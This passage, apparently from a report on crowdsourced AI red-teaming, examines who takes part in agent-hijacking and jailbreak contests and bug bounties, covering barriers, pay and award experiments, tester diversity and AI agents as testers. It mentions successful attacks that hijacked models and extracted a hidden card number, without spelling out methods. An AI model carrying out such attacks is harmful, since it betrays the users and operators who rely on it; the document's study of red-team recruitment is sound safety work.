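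Gray Swan's agent challenge earlier that year drew about four times as many people as the hijacking contest and had about four times its $40,000 prize pool. This suggests that larger prizes attract more people, although two contests are far too few to establish a rule. The hijacking contest has since become a regular event, with several rounds between April and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). More rounds give newcomers more chances to enter but also give regulars more practice.

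The 50 most active entrants in the first hijacking contest made about 88% of the 271,588 attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. They also had about 88% of the successes, so their success rate per attempt was close to average. These figures suggest that persistence mattered at least as much as skill, although Dziemian and colleagues describe a small number of skilled participants with a disproportionate influence on the results. Another possibility is that the most active entrants chose harder targets.

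Citizen science has the same pattern. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni (2015) studied the first 180 days of seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers do tasks such as classifying pictures of galaxies.

| Measure | Result across the seven projects |
|---|---|
| Participants | 100,386 |
| Unpaid hours | 129,540 |
| Share of classifications by the top tenth | 71–88%, with an average of 79% |
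| Participants who never came back after the first day | 73% |
| Share of classifications by those one-day participants | 15% |

The top tenth of contributors did more mostly because they spent more hours. They also worked slightly faster, but usually not on their first day, which suggests that they learned with practice. Organisers who drive away beginners may therefore lose some future regulars.

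This study can't show how valuable one-day visitors are to AI testing, because a visitor there may notice a flaw that no regular would recognise. On Zooniverse, a regular can usually classify the galaxy that a visitor would have.

Terms can also limit how much regular contributors dominate. At DEF CON, the three winners made 58 of the 2,702 accepted submissions, or about 2%. Participants worked in 50-minute slots, which made it hard for one person to do 60 times as much as another.

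### What keeps people out

The most detailed evidence on barriers comes from ordinary software security. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bounty hunters to list what affected their work, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Of the 16 challenges rated, lack of time ranked 13th, restrictions on disclosure 14th, legal threats 15th, and language or communication difficulties last.

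These barriers may be serious despite their low ratings. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but couldn't. A barrier that had already kept out everyone it seriously affected would get a low rating from the people who remained.

Unpaid work probably excludes the most people, especially carers and those with more than one job. If an attempt takes a minute, each of the 50 regulars in the hijacking contest spent about 80 hours over three weeks. Four of the bounty hunters interviewed also kept a full-time job for financial stability. This is fairly good evidence that spare time affects who does most of the testing, but it doesn't show who would join if organisers paid for their time.

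Experience requirements exclude beginners, and in private programmes this is deliberate. On bounty platforms they can also be circular. Hunters usually earn a reputation by having reports accepted, but they told Akgul and colleagues that staff don't take people without a reputation seriously, and that a good reputation brings private invitations. It is less clear what organisers lose by excluding beginners. A Melbourne lawyer did best in Gray Swan's first contest, but this is only one example of what they might lose.

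Identity and tax checks are a problem for people who lack documents or need a pseudonym. Gray Swan allows each person one registration, and makes winners responsible for their taxes and for checking that they may legally accept a prize. Someone who wins $100 could spend much of it on finding out whether they can accept it. Nobody seems to have counted the people who give up at this stage. The nearest evidence comes from bug hunters, who rated easy payment as the most useful of 13 platform features. Some wanted to be paid in an international currency or cryptocurrency.

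Country rules are the clearest limit on who can take part. In mid-2025 Gray Swan barred participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, which together have nearly 300 million people. US sanctions are a likely reason. The rule's effect on findings is harder to estimate. An Iranian might be the first to notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about local medicines, but a Persian speaker in Toronto could find many of the same problems.

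The language barrier probably excludes people who could test a model well but can't write a convincing report in English. They would also be unlikely to answer a survey of successful bounty hunters, so the low rating for this barrier is weak evidence. Organisers can design exercises that favour people who speak other languages. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held an exercise on bias across nine countries and languages, both online and in person, where knowing a language other than English was presumably an advantage.

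Non-disclosure agreements are likely to deter academics who need publications and testers who want to warn the public. There is little direct evidence of this, since few hunters rated secrecy as a serious problem. Secrecy may also affect people who never sign an agreement. In the interviews, 18 of the 24 hunters said they learned from published reports, and ten used them to judge programmes. If most AI testing remains confidential, beginners will have fewer examples to study.

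Bans on automated tools, such as Gray Swan's, shut out people whose main skill is building them. A ban might also discourage someone who relies on AI to turn rough notes into fluent English. But it protects amateurs from competing with software that can make thousands of attempts overnight. These effects are guesses, because no contest has published a comparison of its entrants with and without a ban.

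### What bounty hunters want

Akgul and colleagues used the ratings to estimate a "worth" for each benefit of bounty hunting. In their model, the chance that a hunter prefers benefit j to benefit k is:

P = wⱼ ÷ (wⱼ + wₖ)

Here wⱼ and wₖ are the worths of the two benefits. Money has a worth of 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so the model gives an 80% chance that a hunter considers money more important than reputation. The last column below shows the result of the same formula for other benefits.

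| Benefit | Worth | Chance of ranking above reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | 80% |
| Learning | 0.170 | 78% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 74% |
| Legal safe harbor | 0.118 | 71% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 66% |
| Career | 0.091 | 65% |
| Helping others | 0.062 | 56% |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 0.013 | 21% |

Money is bug hunters' main motive, with learning a close second. One hunter looked for programmes that paid nothing because bugs were easier to find there. An unpaid programme may therefore still attract people, but they may be beginners who leave once they can earn money elsewhere.

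When bug bounty hunters chose between programmes, scope mattered more than the reward, with a worth of 0.156 against 0.120. Many thought a wide scope gave them a better chance of finding something. Six interviewees would not consider a programme without a safe harbor. An AI company might attract more testers by accepting more kinds of flaws than by raising its top prize.

These statements come from people who already hunt for bugs, so they can't show what would happen if an organiser changed its terms. The group was also unusual. Of the 159 people who rated the factors, 147 were men, two were women, and 124 were under 30. Someone who tests a chatbot because it insulted their religion may have very different motives.

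### Experiments on small payments and awards

Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but none of the main ones concerns AI testing. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that a small payment could produce worse results than no payment. Their 1998 working paper, *Pay Enough*, has the detailed results.

In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa, in four groups of 40, answered 50 questions from a kind of IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels for turning up, and three of the groups also received a payment for each correct answer.

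| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

Much of the drop came from students who hardly tried. Without those who got fewer than 16 answers right, the unpaid group averaged 33.1 and the group paid the lowest rate averaged 30.7, a difference that is not statistically significant.

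In the second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were promised 1% of their takings collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219.

The evidence that small payments do harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If payment had no effect, chance would produce gaps as large as those between the unpaid and lowest-paid groups about 9% of the time in the first experiment and 10% in the second. Researchers usually want less than 5%. The charity experiment also used only two groups of 15 pairs for each rate, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result. The test experiment gives much stronger evidence that a decent payment works better than a tiny one.

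Of 53 students who played employers, 46 chose to pay someone 0.1 shekels per answer out of their own earnings, although the unpaid group did better. Organisers may likewise be wrong to assume that any reward is better than none.

These experiments measured effort among participants who had already turned up, so the results can't show whom a small reward attracts. What counts as small in AI testing is also unclear, since a $250 bounty might please a student but insult a security engineer who spent a week on the report.

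Awards without money can also encourage people to keep contributing. In the Wikipedia experiment mentioned earlier, Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, studied 4,007 new editors of the German-language site. Each month for 11 months, she gave a digital award to 150 newcomers chosen at random from those who had passed a basic screening. In the following month, 42% of the recipients were active, compared with 35% of the others, or about ten extra active editors for every 150 awards. The difference shrank but remained detectable for a year.

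The recipients used pseudonyms and got no money or career benefit, so the award itself must have had an effect. Bounty hunters gave reputation a low rating, but they may want different things from unpaid editors. Gallus measured whether newcomers stayed, not whether awards brought in new people. Her newcomers had also already edited at least twice and could see their work in a public encyclopedia. A tester who can't tell anyone about a finding might care less about an award.

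The closest experimental evidence on who joins comes from Zooniverse. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) reports a randomised trial in which small clarifications of a task's objectives changed how volunteers performed. It also reports suggestive evidence that the clarifications changed the motivations and backgrounds of the people who contributed. If a few words can change who contributes to a simple unpaid task, a paragraph about secrecy or prizes could plausibly change who takes part in AI testing, but nobody has run that trial.

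### Why different testers find different flaws

Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of similar attacks that worked, with small changes, in several scenarios and on several models. Four of the five groups each came from a single person. The most widely effective group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If the person who found it had been unable to enter, the contest could have made the models look much more secure, though somebody else might have found it later.

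Testers' knowledge matters as well as their persistence. The study of South Korean participants found that people may notice prejudice against their own group that others would miss. Their interests matter too. Of the 17,469 conversations across DEF CON's 21 challenges, 2,350 were for the challenge about revealing a hidden credit card number, and only 414 were for one on whether models behaved worse in languages other than English.

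A larger crowd is an inefficient way to fix this. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong drug dose in Polish, and each Polish-speaking tester has a 10% chance of noticing. If n of them test it independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is:

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Testers | Polish speakers | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people, of whom 1% speak Polish | 5 | 41% |
| 1,000 people, of whom 1% speak Polish | 10 | 65% |
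| The original 500 plus 20 more Polish speakers | 25 | 93% |

In this example, recruiting 20 suitable people helps far more than recruiting 500 at random. The percentages are invented, and real testers are never fully independent. The example also shows why Gray Swan needs more than a total to support its claim that 23,000 people bring varied cultural and linguistic perspectives. A customer would learn much more from a count of active testers by language.

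Recruiting a varied group of testers means spending money on translation, judges for nine languages and travel, and that money could fund more attempts instead. If any skilled tester could find a flaw, the extra attempts may be the better choice. Spending less on variety is harder to justify when the organiser claims to have tested a product for the whole public.

### Companies and AI agents as testers

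Outside contributors increasingly include companies, some of which use their own AI agents. In May 2026 HackerOne introduced a separate category for them, governed by its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026). A member is commercial if it is a company, acts for one, or receives outside pay for its work on the platform. People who team up, or who set up a company only to collect their own rewards, still count as individuals.

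Commercial members of HackerOne must use a labelled account and identify its users. At least one owner must verify their identity every year, and HackerOne may ask for more information to comply with laws against money laundering. Users may not resubmit a report from a different account. A company working on someone else's behalf must tell HackerOne.

These rules make it harder for a firm to pose as one very productive person. Other contributors still can't tell from a member's category whether they are competing with software, because the category depends on who controls and pays for the work. For example, one person who runs a hundred AI agents at home could be an individual member, while a firm with three human testers is commercial.

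The terms are probably easier for a large firm to handle than for a small one, especially outside the US. Disputes go to arbitration in English, and the legal seat is London for firms registered outside the US. Commercial members also need permission to put confidential vulnerability details into third-party AI tools. A company with its own model may be able to avoid this restriction, but a two-person firm that rents one can't.

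AI agents have become serious competitors to human testers. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, a December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan found that purpose-built agents could outperform most human security professionals in realistic tests, at a fraction of the cost. Agents have improved a great deal since then. If they report most of the easy flaws first, beginners will have more of their reports marked as duplicates and earn fewer of the small rewards that keep them going while they learn.

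Excluding agents altogether would make tests less realistic, because attackers use them too. Agents can also help people take part, for instance by translating a report or repeating a test 50 times. But a thousand copies of one agent are likely to share many blind spots, so they are a poor substitute for a thousand people with different experiences.

An organiser could rank people who work by hand separately from those who use agents, and reserve some of the prize money for each group. It would also need a way to catch people who secretly use agents in the manual ranking, which is difficult when entrants work at home but much easier at a supervised event like DEF CON, with supplied laptops and short slots.
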